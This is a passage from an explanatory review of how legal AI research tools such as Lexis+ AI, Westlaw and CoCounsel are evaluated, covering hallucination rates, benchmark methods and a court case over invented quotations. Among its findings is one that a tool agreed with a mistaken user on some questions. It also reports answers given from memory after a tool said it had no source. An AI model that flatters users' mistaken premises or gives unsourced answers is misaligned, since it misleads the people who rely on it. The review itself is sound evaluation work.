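| The model made an error of reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model agreed with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Poor search was the most common problem for Lexis+ AI. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, it used a source on "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but unrelated term. Some searches fail because finding the right source requires legal analysis. On a bar-exam question about whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases, when the real issue was negligence.

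Curation did little to keep the tools from using sources that did not apply. Lawyers need overruled cases and cases from every jurisdiction, so a legal research database has to contain them. Even if every document is authentic, many will not apply to a given question. For example, Lexis+ AI answered a question about a deadline under one bankruptcy rule with a case about deadlines in tax court. A collection limited to one country's current guidance would avoid much of this problem, but could not support research into case law.

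Westlaw more often found useful material but misread it, an error that better search would not correct. In one answer it reported that a court had recognised the property rights of players in the online game Second Life, but in the cited passage the court was describing what the company behind the game had announced. In several others it stated the opposite of what a court had decided, and once it claimed that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on federal law, which is impossible.

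The citation system may also have hidden some of Westlaw's mistakes. Westlaw puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law, and the researchers never saw its assistant cite a flagged case. But they often saw it repeat a statement from an overruled case without a citation. They suspect that the software writes the answer first, then adds citations in a second pass and leaves out any flagged case. If so, the overruled law stays in the answer, and readers lose the link that would have shown them it was overruled.

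### The companies' replies

The study's first version, from May 2024, did not cover Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. In Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial Legal Products and Their Intended Use*, Emily Colbert, who is responsible for Practical Law, wrote that the company had not built Ask Practical Law AI to research cases and statutes, and had designed it to decline questions unrelated to the Practical Law library. This is a good explanation for many of the refusals but a weaker one for the errors, because an assistant working as designed should have declined those questions too.

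LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) also called the comparison unfair, noting that the executive who spoke of reducing hallucinations "to nearly zero" was talking about the Westlaw product, which the study had not tested. Greg Lambert, a law-firm technologist, put the Ginsburg question to that product and got a correct answer. Daniel Ho, one of the study's authors, replied that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access. The company later provided access, in the days before publication according to Colbert, but after publication according to the researchers.

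The product that Thomson Reuters had called suitable for the task hallucinated on twice as many questions as the one it had called unsuitable, but it also gave twice as many accurate answers. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024) reports that the company confirmed this product "leverages innovations in Casetext", so Casetext's earlier promise is relevant to it too.

Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, responded in a post for Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests showed accuracy of about 90%. The tests used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers marked each answer, and a third settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford study had included types of question that Westlaw's customers rarely or never ask.

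The most unusual question types don't explain the gap, because leaving out the false-premise and factual questions raises Westlaw's hallucination rate from 33% to 37%. The remaining questions may still have been harder than a typical customer's, and the marking may have been stricter than the company's, since one false remark on a side issue was enough to fail an answer. Thomson Reuters may also exclude refusals, in which case its 90% should be compared with about 56%, the accurate share of Westlaw's answers once the incomplete ones are left out. Without the company's questions and marking rules, outsiders can't tell how much of the gap each difference explains.

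LexisNexis welcomed its lead over its competitor but disputed the error rate. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext that the company's own analysis had found far fewer hallucinations and that the researchers had defined "hallucination" broadly. He added that an upgrade in late April 2024, after the test, had addressed many of the problems.

LexisNexis explained in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses at More Than Three* that its promise was "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free", meaning that a linked citation leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues object that an assistant could keep this promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer. They also mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI cited cases supposedly decided in 2025, which would mean that some of its citations failed even this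 narrow test.

### What the test can and cannot measure

The researchers wanted to test the companies' claim that retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination, and 202 hard but realistic questions were enough to show that it had not. Because they deliberately chose difficult questions, 17% and 33% are not estimates of how often a lawyer would encounter a hallucination in everyday work.

The test is less informative about how much retrieval helps. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 61% fewer questions than GPT-4, but the two differed in more than retrieval. LexisNexis has its own software for interpreting questions, ranking sources and validating citations, and its underlying model may be different. To make GPT-4's answers comparable with the products', the researchers also instructed it to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". These instructions probably raised its error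 rate by making it less likely to decline to answer. Isolating the effect of retrieval would require giving one model the same questions and instructions with and without documents.

### Newer versions in court

Both companies have since replaced the tested products. LexisNexis launched Protégé in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters launched CoCounsel Legal that August. The best-documented failure of a newer version is in *United States v. Farris* (2026), a decision of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer, was appealing a client's prison sentence. A member of his staff uploaded case documents to CoCounsel, which drafted the main brief, and Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572* dates the filing to 21 October 2025.

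The judges became suspicious when they saw that the file's name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources. The sources themselves were real, and consisted of two earlier decisions of the same court and the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines. The brief also misdescribed both decisions. It claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in one, when the court had upheld it. Howe accepted that the AI had produced the quotations and that he had failed to check the draft properly. The court removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.

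Magesh and colleagues found the same kinds of error in the older Westlaw product, and the court cited their study when it warned lawyers about tools from trusted providers. *Farris* shows that a product from a company with one of the largest legal databases could still attach invented quotations to real sources in late 2025. But it is weak evidence of CoCounsel's reliability, because it is one case and nobody knows how many accurate briefs lawyers have prepared with the same software. Drafting a brief is also a different task from answering a research question, and the opinion does not establish whether the feature Howe's office used searched Westlaw's cases while drafting.

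No one appears to have published a repeat of the Stanford test on the newer products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a commentary written after *Farris*, mentions none and advises caution in applying the 2024 results to current versions. A later comparison of legal research products by the evaluation company Vals AI used its own questions, so it cannot show whether Lexis or Westlaw has improved on the Stanford test. Magesh and colleagues have kept a random half of their questions unpublished for future tests. That should keep those questions out of models' training data, but the researchers had to type every question into the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters websites, so the companies may have them all.

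## Legal research products against ChatGPT and against human lawyers

Magesh and colleagues compared Lexis and Westlaw with GPT-4, which had no documents to search. General models can now search the web, read court opinions in free databases and cite what they find, so a legal publisher's collection has to offer more than that to be worth paying for. No published test seems to compare current general models and legal products on the same questions. The closest evidence is a 2026 benchmark of general models with and without search, and an older comparison of ChatGPT with three legal products.

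### What search adds to a strong model

In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Vals AI tested 13 general models released between February and June 2026. Fifteen practising lawyers wrote and reviewed the 413 questions, all on American law, and each question took about four hours' work. One question is whether a haulage company can stop paying rent on two leased refrigerated trailers that broke down shortly before their manufacturer went bankrupt.

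Each model answered the questions once with tools and once without, when it had to answer immediately from memory. The tools let it search the web and the free case-law database CourtListener, then read and query what it found, for up to three hours per question.

Every question has a checklist of things a correct answer must contain, about nine on average, including the statutes or cases it must cite. An answer is fully correct only if it meets every item and its links lead to the sources it claims. The researchers also report partial credit, which is the share of the checklist the answer earned, with important items counting for more. Four of the models show the pattern:

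| Model | Partial credit, without tools | Partial credit, with tools | Fully correct, without tools | Fully correct, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.0% | 85.4% | 8.7% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 83.4% | 6.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.8% | 75.4% | 6.5% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 42.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% | 12.6% |

Drozdov and colleagues point out that the strongest models lost the most without tools. Opus 4.8 lost 34 points, while GPT-5.4-mini lost 10. The strict scoring partly explains this, because a model that already has most of an answer needs only a few more items to pass. On partial credit, GPT-5.4-mini gained 25 points from its tools and Opus 4.8 gained 22. But neither measure gives any sign that stronger models need to look things up less.

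The comparison probably exaggerates the value of search itself, because a model without tools had to recall working web addresses from memory and had no chance to check and revise a draft. Partial credit is the fairer measure, and by that measure tools reduced the share of available points that Opus 4.8 missed from 37% to about 15%.

How a model searches also matters. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did almost equally well from memory, but with tools GPT-5.5 was fully correct about twice as often. The stronger models put more of their effort into reading and verifying sources. More searching did not by itself produce more correct answers. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls per question and was fully correct on 15.5%, while Opus 4.8 averaged 29 calls.

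These scores are not hallucination rates. An answer can fail because it left something out, even if everything in it is true. On the trailer question, Opus 4.8 failed because it missed one checklist item, although all eight sources it cited passed the check. Kimi K2.6 met every item but failed because it cited nothing. The checklist covers only what an answer must contain, so a false remark on a side issue may not lower the score. The Stanford researchers would have failed the whole answer for such a remark.

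Scores have risen since. On Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a public leaderboard that uses 208 of the questions, Gemini 4 Carbon led on 5 November with 55.77%, one question ahead of three other models. The top score in July was 48%, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026). Newer models do not always do better. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored slightly below GPT-5.5. Small differences mean little, because another model, GPT-5.4, grades the answers. In a trial on 45 answers, it agreed with the majority of three lawyers about 87% of the time on whether an answer was fully correct.

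A model can have the documents it needs and still miss something the job requires, so better search would not fix every remaining problem. Harvey, a legal AI company, has a benchmark in which each task comes with its own set of documents, so the model does not have to find the law in an open-ended search. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* reports that the leading system completed only about a quarter of the tasks in October 2026. In an earlier independent test, the best plain model met about 83% of the individual criteria. The tasks are long pieces of client work, so these scores are not comparable with those for research questions.

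Legal Research Bench did not include commercial legal products or human lawyers. It also gave the models web search and case-law search together, so it cannot show how much a specialised collection adds to web search.

### Three legal products and ChatGPT

Vals AI's *VLAIR*, an October 2025 report, compared specialised collections with the open web, using systems from July 2025. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Hastings contributed 200 questions typical of private practice in the United States. Vals AI put the questions to ChatGPT with web search and to the legal research products Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers from an American firm also answered them, without generative AI. Vals AI later dropped one question because of an error in its wording.

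At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing who or what had written it. They used three criteria:

- **Accuracy (50% of the overall score):** whether the answer is right in substance, without errors or important omissions.
- **Authoritativeness (40%):** whether it cites relevant law that exists and is still valid, including the sources in the reference answer.
- **Appropriateness (10%):** whether it is clear enough to send to a colleague or client.

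The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy, the three legal products scored between 78% and 81%, with an average of 80%, and ChatGPT also scored 80%. ChatGPT was more accurate than the legal products' average on five of the ten types of question.

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) mistakenly treats the accuracy score as the percentage of correct answers when it concludes that roughly one answer in five contains errors. The markers gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, and an answer with minor errors or omissions could still earn two. A product could therefore score 80% with full marks on 80% of questions and zero on the rest, or with full marks on only 40% and two points on the other 60%.

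The products differed more clearly on authoritativeness, where the legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on average. Vals AI attributes this to their access to proprietary databases. That is plausible, but the products may also differ from ChatGPT in their models and in how firmly their instructions require citations. The criterion also rewards citing a higher court, or the particular source the question's author had in mind, so the six-point gap does not measure how often a citation failed to support a claim. Before marking, Vals AI removed links to the products' private databases to hide which product had written each answer. The markers could therefore follow only public links, and it is hard to tell whether this helped the legal products or ChatGPT.

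ChatGPT gave better citations than the legal products on one type of question, the type that needed the most recent information. Legal products often search only their own databases, which may not yet include something published last week.

ChatGPT and Midpage each reported on eight questions that they could not find the law they needed, and Alexi did so on two. After reporting that it could not find a particular statute or judgment, ChatGPT often answered anyway from what it had learned in training, and the markers sometimes gave it partial points. A lawyer might find such an answer useful as a lead, but it has no source behind it, which retrieval is supposed to prevent.

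The questions also made retrieval easier than it is in practice, because each one specified where to search, for instance "Search California primary law to answer this question." Choosing the right jurisdiction is part of legal research, and Magesh and colleagues had found that the Lexis and Westlaw assistants often relied on sources that did not apply.

The larger weakness is that the results cover only some vendors, and neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters is among them. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from every task except legal research in Vals AI's first study. Vals AI then moved legal research to the October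 report, which does not include the product. A company with poor results has more reason to withdraw, so the published scores may make legal products as a group look better than they are. The tie on accuracy is also weak evidence about Lexis and Westlaw, whose collections took decades to build. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

Since then, the distinction between legal and general products has blurred. Microsoft launched Copilot for Legal on 15 October 2026, and Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal, Becoming the Fourth AI Giant*, counts it as the fourth such move by a large AI company in five months. Midpage already works inside ChatGPT. A law firm's choice increasingly depends on which collections a general model can search.

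### Questions that cover several states

Fourteen of the Vals AI questions asked about the law of more than one jurisdiction. Scores on these were 14 points lower on average, though ChatGPT did no worse than usual. These questions are hard for retrieval because the assistant must find the right provision separately for each place, and one failed search can make the whole answer wrong. The only question about all 50 states asked how many require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. Counsel Stack ran out of time, and Alexi summarised a secondary source instead of searching each state's law. ChatGPT got the substance right but cited only an article on the subject.

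Newer models have similar trouble. In tests by Drozdov and colleagues, 20.4% of answers were fully correct when the question required reconciling several sources, such as the laws of different states or conflicting decisions, compared with 29.9% on other questions. All 13 models did worse on the questions that required reconciliation, and longer checklists do not explain the difference.

Vals AI expected legal products to do much better on 50-state questions if they had a feature designed for such questions. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested two of these features, both from companies missing from the Vals AI results, on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether particular states have particular rules on unemployment insurance. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Westlaw's tool often reported rules that did not exist, and half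 of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI instead tended to miss rules, finding only 29% of those listed in the reference answers.

A research system called STARA scored 83% on the same questions. It attaches definitions, cross-references and parent provisions to each section of a state's code, then uses a language model to judge whether each section that passes a keyword filter is relevant. Lexis and Westlaw surely hold the same statutes, so the difference probably comes from how the systems search and process them. However, some of the researchers had built STARA. Westlaw's tool also accepts only 300 characters, so they had to cut most of the background they gave the other two.

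### How often the lawyers were wrong

These tests often use human work as the answer key, and it contains mistakes too. The reference answers for the unemployment questions came from attorneys at the US Department of Labor, who spend more than six months on each year's survey of state law. When Afane and colleagues checked STARA's apparent errors against the statutes, they found that many were rules the attorneys had missed. For example, STARA listed five states that the official survey had left out, all with programmes or laws to help unemployed people start businesses. These corrections raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%, so about half of its apparent errors were mistakes in the answer key. The researchers did not make the same corrections for Westlaw and Lexis+ AI, whose true scores may also be higher.

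The lawyers in the Vals AI study appear to have done worse than the AI products, and LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports the result that way. The lawyers' overall score was five to nine points lower. Vals AI also states that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by 31 points on average, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points where they did better. These margins are harder to accept, because together they would give the AI products an overall lead of about 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), which the overall scores rule out.

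The lawyers were experienced researchers with two weeks to reply, and they could use any tool except generative AI. But they could not question a client or ask anyone to clarify a vague question. They also tended to write short answers, which lost points whenever the reference answer contained more. Some of these short answers left out important information. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over non-profit organisations, the lawyers did not explain the exceptions and scored 18%, while every AI product scored at least 80%.

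Another question asked about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed "broker" in California. The lawyers scored 100% and the AI products between 3% and 80%. The lawyers understood that the question was about securities, but some of the products answered as if it were about real estate.

The lawyers also had fewer answers scored zero, the mark for a reply that was missing or wrong in substance. Someone who must rely on a single answer may reasonably prefer a source with a lower average score but fewer zeros.

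### Law students with and without AI

None of these tests accounts for the checking that lawyers are supposed to do on an assistant's output. In *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (Insurance Thought Leadership), one of the researchers behind a trial of two AI tools argues that the important comparison is between lawyers who use AI and similar lawyers who do not. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) report the trial in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, which first appeared as a working paper in March 2025. Theirs was the first randomised controlled trial of either retrieval or reasoning models in legal work.

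The 127 participants were upper-level law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. Each completed six tasks that the researchers had developed with practising lawyers, including a client email, a legal memo, a non-disclosure agreement and the analysis of a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit). They did two tasks without AI, two with Vincent AI and two with o1-preview, in random order and combination. Vincent AI is a legal research tool that retrieves sources from the collection of its maker, vLex. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, had no retrieval in this trial.

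LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the main results, compared with students working without AI:

| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in quality, on four of the six tasks | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Reduction in time, on five of the six tasks | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Hallucinations in all the submitted work | 3 | 11 |

Students without AI produced roughly as many hallucinations as those with Vincent AI, according to the abstract of the working paper, also titled *AI-Powered Lawyering*. vLex goes further in its press release, *Ready for Primetime* (2025), and advertises "even fewer than humans". The students with Vincent AI produced only three hallucinations, so a difference of one or two would mean nothing.

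Even the gap between 3 and 11 hallucinations may be due to chance. If both tools were equally likely to cause a hallucination, and each one arose independently, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. Both rates were also low. Each condition covered about 254 pieces of work, so there was roughly one hallucination for every 85 pieces with Vincent AI and one for every 23 with o1-preview.

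Retrieval did not make the work better in other respects. The students wrote deeper legal analysis with o1-preview on three of the six tasks, and it improved overall quality more, and on more tasks, than the retrieval tool did. There was only mixed evidence that either tool improved accuracy, except on the complaint task, where o1-preview helped. The students already had the document they needed to analyse for that task, so a retrieval tool had less to offer.

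Lawyers who choose to use AI may be more skilled, or more careless, than those who don't, so a comparison of their ordinary work would mix those differences with the effect of the tool. The trial avoided this problem by assigning conditions at random and having every student work under all three. It also measured the finished work, after the students could catch the tools' mistakes, so a benchmark of the tools alone might have found many more errors.

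However, the study did not isolate the effect of retrieval. Vincent AI also supplied ready-made prompts and ran on a different model from o1-preview, and either difference could have affected the number of hallucinations. OpenAI and vLex provided free access to their tools but did not fund the research. The participants were students, who may check answers better or worse than busy lawyers do, and the tools date from 2024.

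Schwarcz and colleagues expected a tool that combined retrieval with a reasoning model to do better than either alone. Such tools are now common, and the strongest models in Legal Research Bench work this way. It would take another trial to measure how many of these tools' errors a lawyer would catch before sending the work out.

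## Eight retrieval systems tested claim by claim on the GDPR and a civil code

Commercial legal assistants differ in their search engines, models and instructions all at once, so outsiders can rarely trace an error to one part. Das and colleagues built their own systems from interchangeable parts. They combined two search methods, BM25 keyword search and a semantic retriever called E5, with four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5. The eight systems answered questions about the GDPR in English and Luxembourg's civil code in French. The benchmark, ClaimRAG-LAW, came out in May 2026, and they published a closer analysis of the same answers in August.

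The tests measured how many errors remained when an assistant had only two laws to search, but not how many errors retrieval removed, because no system answered without documents. The rates may not hold for a system built today, since OpenAI has replaced GPT-5, the newest of the four models tested.

### How the benchmark marks an answer

GPT-4 drafted 369 questions with reference answers from the text of the two laws. A bilingual expert with a doctorate in law spent 55 hours reviewing them, after which 317 pairs remained, 149 on the GDPR and 168 on the civil code. Of these, 268 are general research questions, 33 ask for a specific fact, 13 rest on a false premise and 3 depend on the place or date.

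*RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) introduced the software that breaks each answer into claims, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "a child / can consent from / age 16". A language model then compares each claim with a text and labels it supported, contradicted or, if the text does not settle it, neutral. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) added to this a scoring system that compares each claim with both the reference answer and the retrieved passages.

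One question in the benchmark asks for the minimum age at which a child's consent to data processing is valid under the GDPR. Suppose the reference answer gives only the age of 16, and the search has found Article 8, which contains the rule and its details. An invented answer with four claims would score as follows:

| Claim | In the reference answer | In a retrieved passage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
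| A child can consent from the age of 16 | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Countries may lower the age to 13 | No | Yes | Incorrect, but not unsupported |
| Companies must make reasonable efforts to verify a parent's consent | No | Yes | Incorrect, but not unsupported |
| Companies must keep proof of consent for five years | No | No | Unsupported |

One claim in four is unsupported, so the claim-level error rate is 25%, and the whole answer counts as flawed. "Incorrect" is a harsh label for the two middle claims, which are true and possibly useful. The test for "unsupported" is lenient, because a claim passes if any retrieved passage supports it, even one irrelevant to the question.

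This leniency affects the best-known result. When GPT-5 answered GDPR questions with BM25, 49.6% of its claims matched the reference answers, and another 48.9% appeared only in the retrieved passages. The remaining 1.5% appeared in neither, and Das and colleagues report this figure as the claim-level hallucination rate.

### Error rates for the eight systems

| System | GDPR: claims per answer | GDPR: unsupported claims | GDPR: flawed answers | Civil code: claims per answer | Civil code: unsupported claims | Civil code: flawed answers |
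|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 6.1 | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| BM25 + Mixtral | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% | 6.4 | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 6.9 | 4.1% | 15.5% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| E5 + Llama | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 5.7 | 11.2% | 32.1% |
| E5 + Mixtral | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.0 | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 4.3 | 3.3% | 9.5% |
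| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 6.2 | 4.9% | 22.0% |

BM25 with GPT-5 had the lowest rate of flawed claims on both laws, but its rate of flawed answers on the GDPR only tied with those of two older systems. Llama did worst, with nearly half of its answers flawed on the GDPR with E5 and on the civil code with BM25.

The earlier estimate that independent errors would put at least one unsupported claim in 24% of this system's GDPR answers is too low. It used the 1.5% rate, which is an average of each answer's own rate and so gives short answers as much weight as long ones. Across all the answers, 51 of roughly 2,670 claims were unsupported, or 1.9%. At that rate, independent errors would affect 29% of answers, but the actual share was 20.1%. The errors therefore cluster more than the first estimate suggested, although some of the gap arises because the answers vary greatly in length. The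 clustering was stronger in the weakest civil-code system, BM25 with Llama, where the same calculation predicts that about 63% of answers would be affected and the actual share was 45.8%.

Even so, 397 of the 654 flawed answers from all eight systems (61%) contained only one unsupported claim. The most in any answer was nine, from E5 with GPT-5 on a question about the civil code. A single error is less damaging than nine, but it may also be harder for a reader to notice among a dozen sound statements.

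Neither search method consistently led to fewer flawed answers. On the GDPR, BM25's passages contained about 86% of the reference answers' claims, compared with about 65% for E5, and GPT-5 gave fewer flawed answers with BM25, as expected. But GPT-4 gave fewer with E5 on both laws, and on the civil code Mixtral's share of flawed answers fell from 41.1% to 13.7% when E5 replaced BM25. Shorter answers explain part of this drop, but not why Mixtral's rate of flaws per claim also fell by more than two thirds. Better retrieval doesn't explain it either, because E5's search scores were also lower than BM25's on the civil code.

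### Strict rates that exceed the looser ones

The August analysis defines a hallucinated claim as one that is either neutral or contradicted. Das and colleagues also report strict rates, which count only contradicted claims and so should never exceed the ordinary rates. But for BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code, the strict share of flawed answers is 16.6%, twice the ordinary 8.3%. The strict rate is higher than the ordinary rate in 5 of the 16 results.

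Neither paper explains this, but the benchmark paper suggests a reason. Its figures for claims found in neither the reference answer nor the passages are identical to the ordinary claim-level rates in the August analysis, so the ordinary rate leaves out any claim supported by the reference answer or a passage. The benchmark paper describes contradiction as a conflict between a claim and the retrieved passages. One text can therefore support a claim while another appears to contradict it. In the example above, the age of 16 matches the reference answer, but the checker might flag a conflict with a passage that mentions 13. The claim would then count towards the strict rate but not the ordinary one.

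Many of the contradictions are probably also false alarms. When the legal expert labelled claims by hand, only 7 of 453 on the GDPR contradicted the source. The precision and recall that Das and colleagues report imply that the software flagged 38 claims as contradictions and was right about one. On the civil code, it flagged 33 claims and caught 8 of the 24 real contradictions. The strict rates, which are meant to isolate the most serious errors, are the least reliable numbers in either paper. GPT-5's true rate of flawed answers on the GDPR could be lower than its strict rate of 10.7%.

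The ordinary rates have problems too. On the GDPR, the software failed to recognise 27% of the claims that the expert considered supported. In the main test, it could accept a claim based on any of several texts, which makes such false alarms less likely but gives it more chances to accept a bad claim. The reference answers also contain unsupported claims. The expert judged 838 claims from 152 of these answers and found that 259 did not follow from the passage on which GPT-4 had based the answer, including 31 that contradicted it. Some of the rest of the 259 may have support elsewhere in the law, but a system that repeated any of the 259 would get credit for it.

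### New questions from a legal expert

GPT-4 wrote the benchmark questions from the text of the two laws, so they may not resemble what people ask. Das and colleagues therefore had a legal expert write 142 new questions, half on each law, and tested six of the eight systems on them. The table compares the shares of flawed answers.

| System | GDPR: benchmark | GDPR: new questions | Civil code: benchmark | Civil code: new questions |
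|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama | 29.5% | 42.3% | 45.8% | 40.8% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 30.9% | 18.3% | 15.5% | 9.9% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 20.1% | 22.5% | 8.3% | 33.8% |
| E5 + Llama | 48.3% | 25.4% | 32.1% | 33.8% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 20.1% | 4.2% | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 36.2% | 18.3% | 22.0% | 25.4% |

BM25 with GPT-5 had the best result of all eight systems on the civil-code benchmark, where 8.3% of its answers were flawed. On the new questions, it tied with a Llama system for second-worst of six, with 24 flawed answers out of 71 (33.8%). Even with so few questions, chance is unlikely to explain this rise. The table's results for GPT-5 therefore do not support the conclusion by Das and colleagues that the ranking of the systems stayed consistent and that their findings carry over to other questions.

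GPT-4 gave fewer flawed answers than GPT-5 in all four comparisons on the new questions. Its rate per claim was also lower, so answer length does not explain the difference. On the civil code with BM25, 3.1% of GPT-4's claims were unsupported, compared with 11.8% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 had lower strict answer-level rates in three of the four comparisons and tied in the fourth, and Das and colleagues infer that it avoids the more severe errors. This is weak evidence because the software has a poor record of detecting contradictions.

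The original benchmark may have favoured BM25 because of how its questions were written. A model that writes a question from a passage tends to reuse the passage's words, which helps keyword search, while a person writing independently is more likely to choose different ones. With the same three models, E5 led to fewer flawed answers than BM25 in all six comparisons on the new questions, but in only three of six on the benchmark.

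### False-premise questions

The original benchmark has only eight false-premise questions on the GDPR and five on the civil code, too few to rank the systems. BM25 with Mixtral gave flawed answers to all five civil-code questions, a 100% error rate. BM25 with GPT-5 made no unsupported claims in its answers to the 13 questions.

That perfect record did not hold on the new questions. Judging by the reported percentages, 26 of the new GDPR questions and 31 of the new civil code questions had false premises. BM25 with GPT-5 gave flawed answers to 8 of these GDPR questions (about 31%) and 10 of these civil code questions (about 32%). Across all six systems, 30% of answers to false-premise questions were flawed, compared with 19% for general research questions. False premises seem to make errors more likely, but they don't explain GPT-5's poor result on the civil code, where it did almost as badly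 on general research questions.

These rates do not directly measure how often a system accepts a false premise. An assistant asked about the non-existent public registry could pass by describing the GDPR's real duties without ever correcting the mistake. *IRB* (2026), a test on general topics, reports the opposite failure in two models, which seemed good at spotting false premises but were prone to applying that label to any question. All the models in that test struggled with false-premise questions, particularly without retrieval, so documents appear to help somewhat.

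Reasoning models also fail to challenge some false assumptions in users' questions. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, found that these models were 2 to 11% more accurate than other models on questions about health, science and general knowledge, but left 26 to 42% of false assumptions unchallenged. How firmly the user stated the assumption still affected the answer. An assistant for the public may therefore need a separate step that checks the question's assumptions against the sources before it answers.

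### Search errors and generation errors

Giving a model the correct documents helps separate its own errors from search errors. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) did this for Canadian case law, with 532 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written from real court decisions. Law students and a paralegal found relevant cases for each question, then checked and edited an answer that Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted from the passages they chose.

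Three models answered each question twice, once with passages retrieved from a collection of 1,117 documents and once with passages retrieved only from the documents the annotators had used. Gemini 2.5 Pro then split the answers into claims and compared the claims with the passages and with the annotators' answers.

| Model | Unsupported claims: full search | Unsupported claims: correct documents | Claims matching the annotators' answer: full search | Claims matching the annotators' answer: correct documents |
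|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.4% | 21.6% | 43.3% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 25.5% | 20.2% | 49.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 29.0% | 25.1% | 42.0% | 57.9% |

Giving the systems the correct documents lowered the share of unsupported claims by only two to five points but raised agreement with the annotators by 14 to 16 points. So when the search goes wrong, the answer is usually supported by its sources but relies on the wrong cases.

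One question came from someone whose former partner kept entering the house, even after the police got involved. Two of the search systems returned a case about police who entered a murder suspect's home without permission. Another returned a case about a man who had abused and threatened his partner in an apartment building, which included nothing about unlawful entry. Both cases overlap with the question but neither addresses what the person needs to know, so a model could summarise either one faithfully without helping them.

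The 14-to-16-point difference probably overstates the effect of poor search. Many cases can support a sound answer, and a model that used good cases the annotators had not chosen would lose points. Experts who reviewed the retrieved documents for 30 questions found that some supposedly irrelevant ones were relevant. However, search could still fail in the second condition, because the system could pick the wrong passage from a correct document.

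Many of the unsupported claims were harmless. Zhao and colleagues examined 25 from Gemini with full search and judged about 40% to be real hallucinations. Most of the rest were introductory or concluding remarks that no source would contain. Since 23.4% of Gemini's claims were unsupported, this suggests that about 9% of all its claims were real errors, though with a sample of 25 the figure could plausibly be from 5 to 14%. A similar sample from Gemma with the correct documents gives about 12%. The paper's headline range of 8 to 29% is wider because its upper end includes every claim that the software flagged for Qwen, harmless or not.

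Some of the real errors would matter a great deal to a client. One answer presented a minority opinion of the Supreme Court of Canada as binding law. Another claimed that solicitor-client privilege did not prevent a disclosure, citing a decision that held it did. A third attributed a British Columbia judgment to the courts of Yukon, apparently to fit the user's location. In each case the model already had the right text and misrepresented it, so finding a better source would not have prevented the error.

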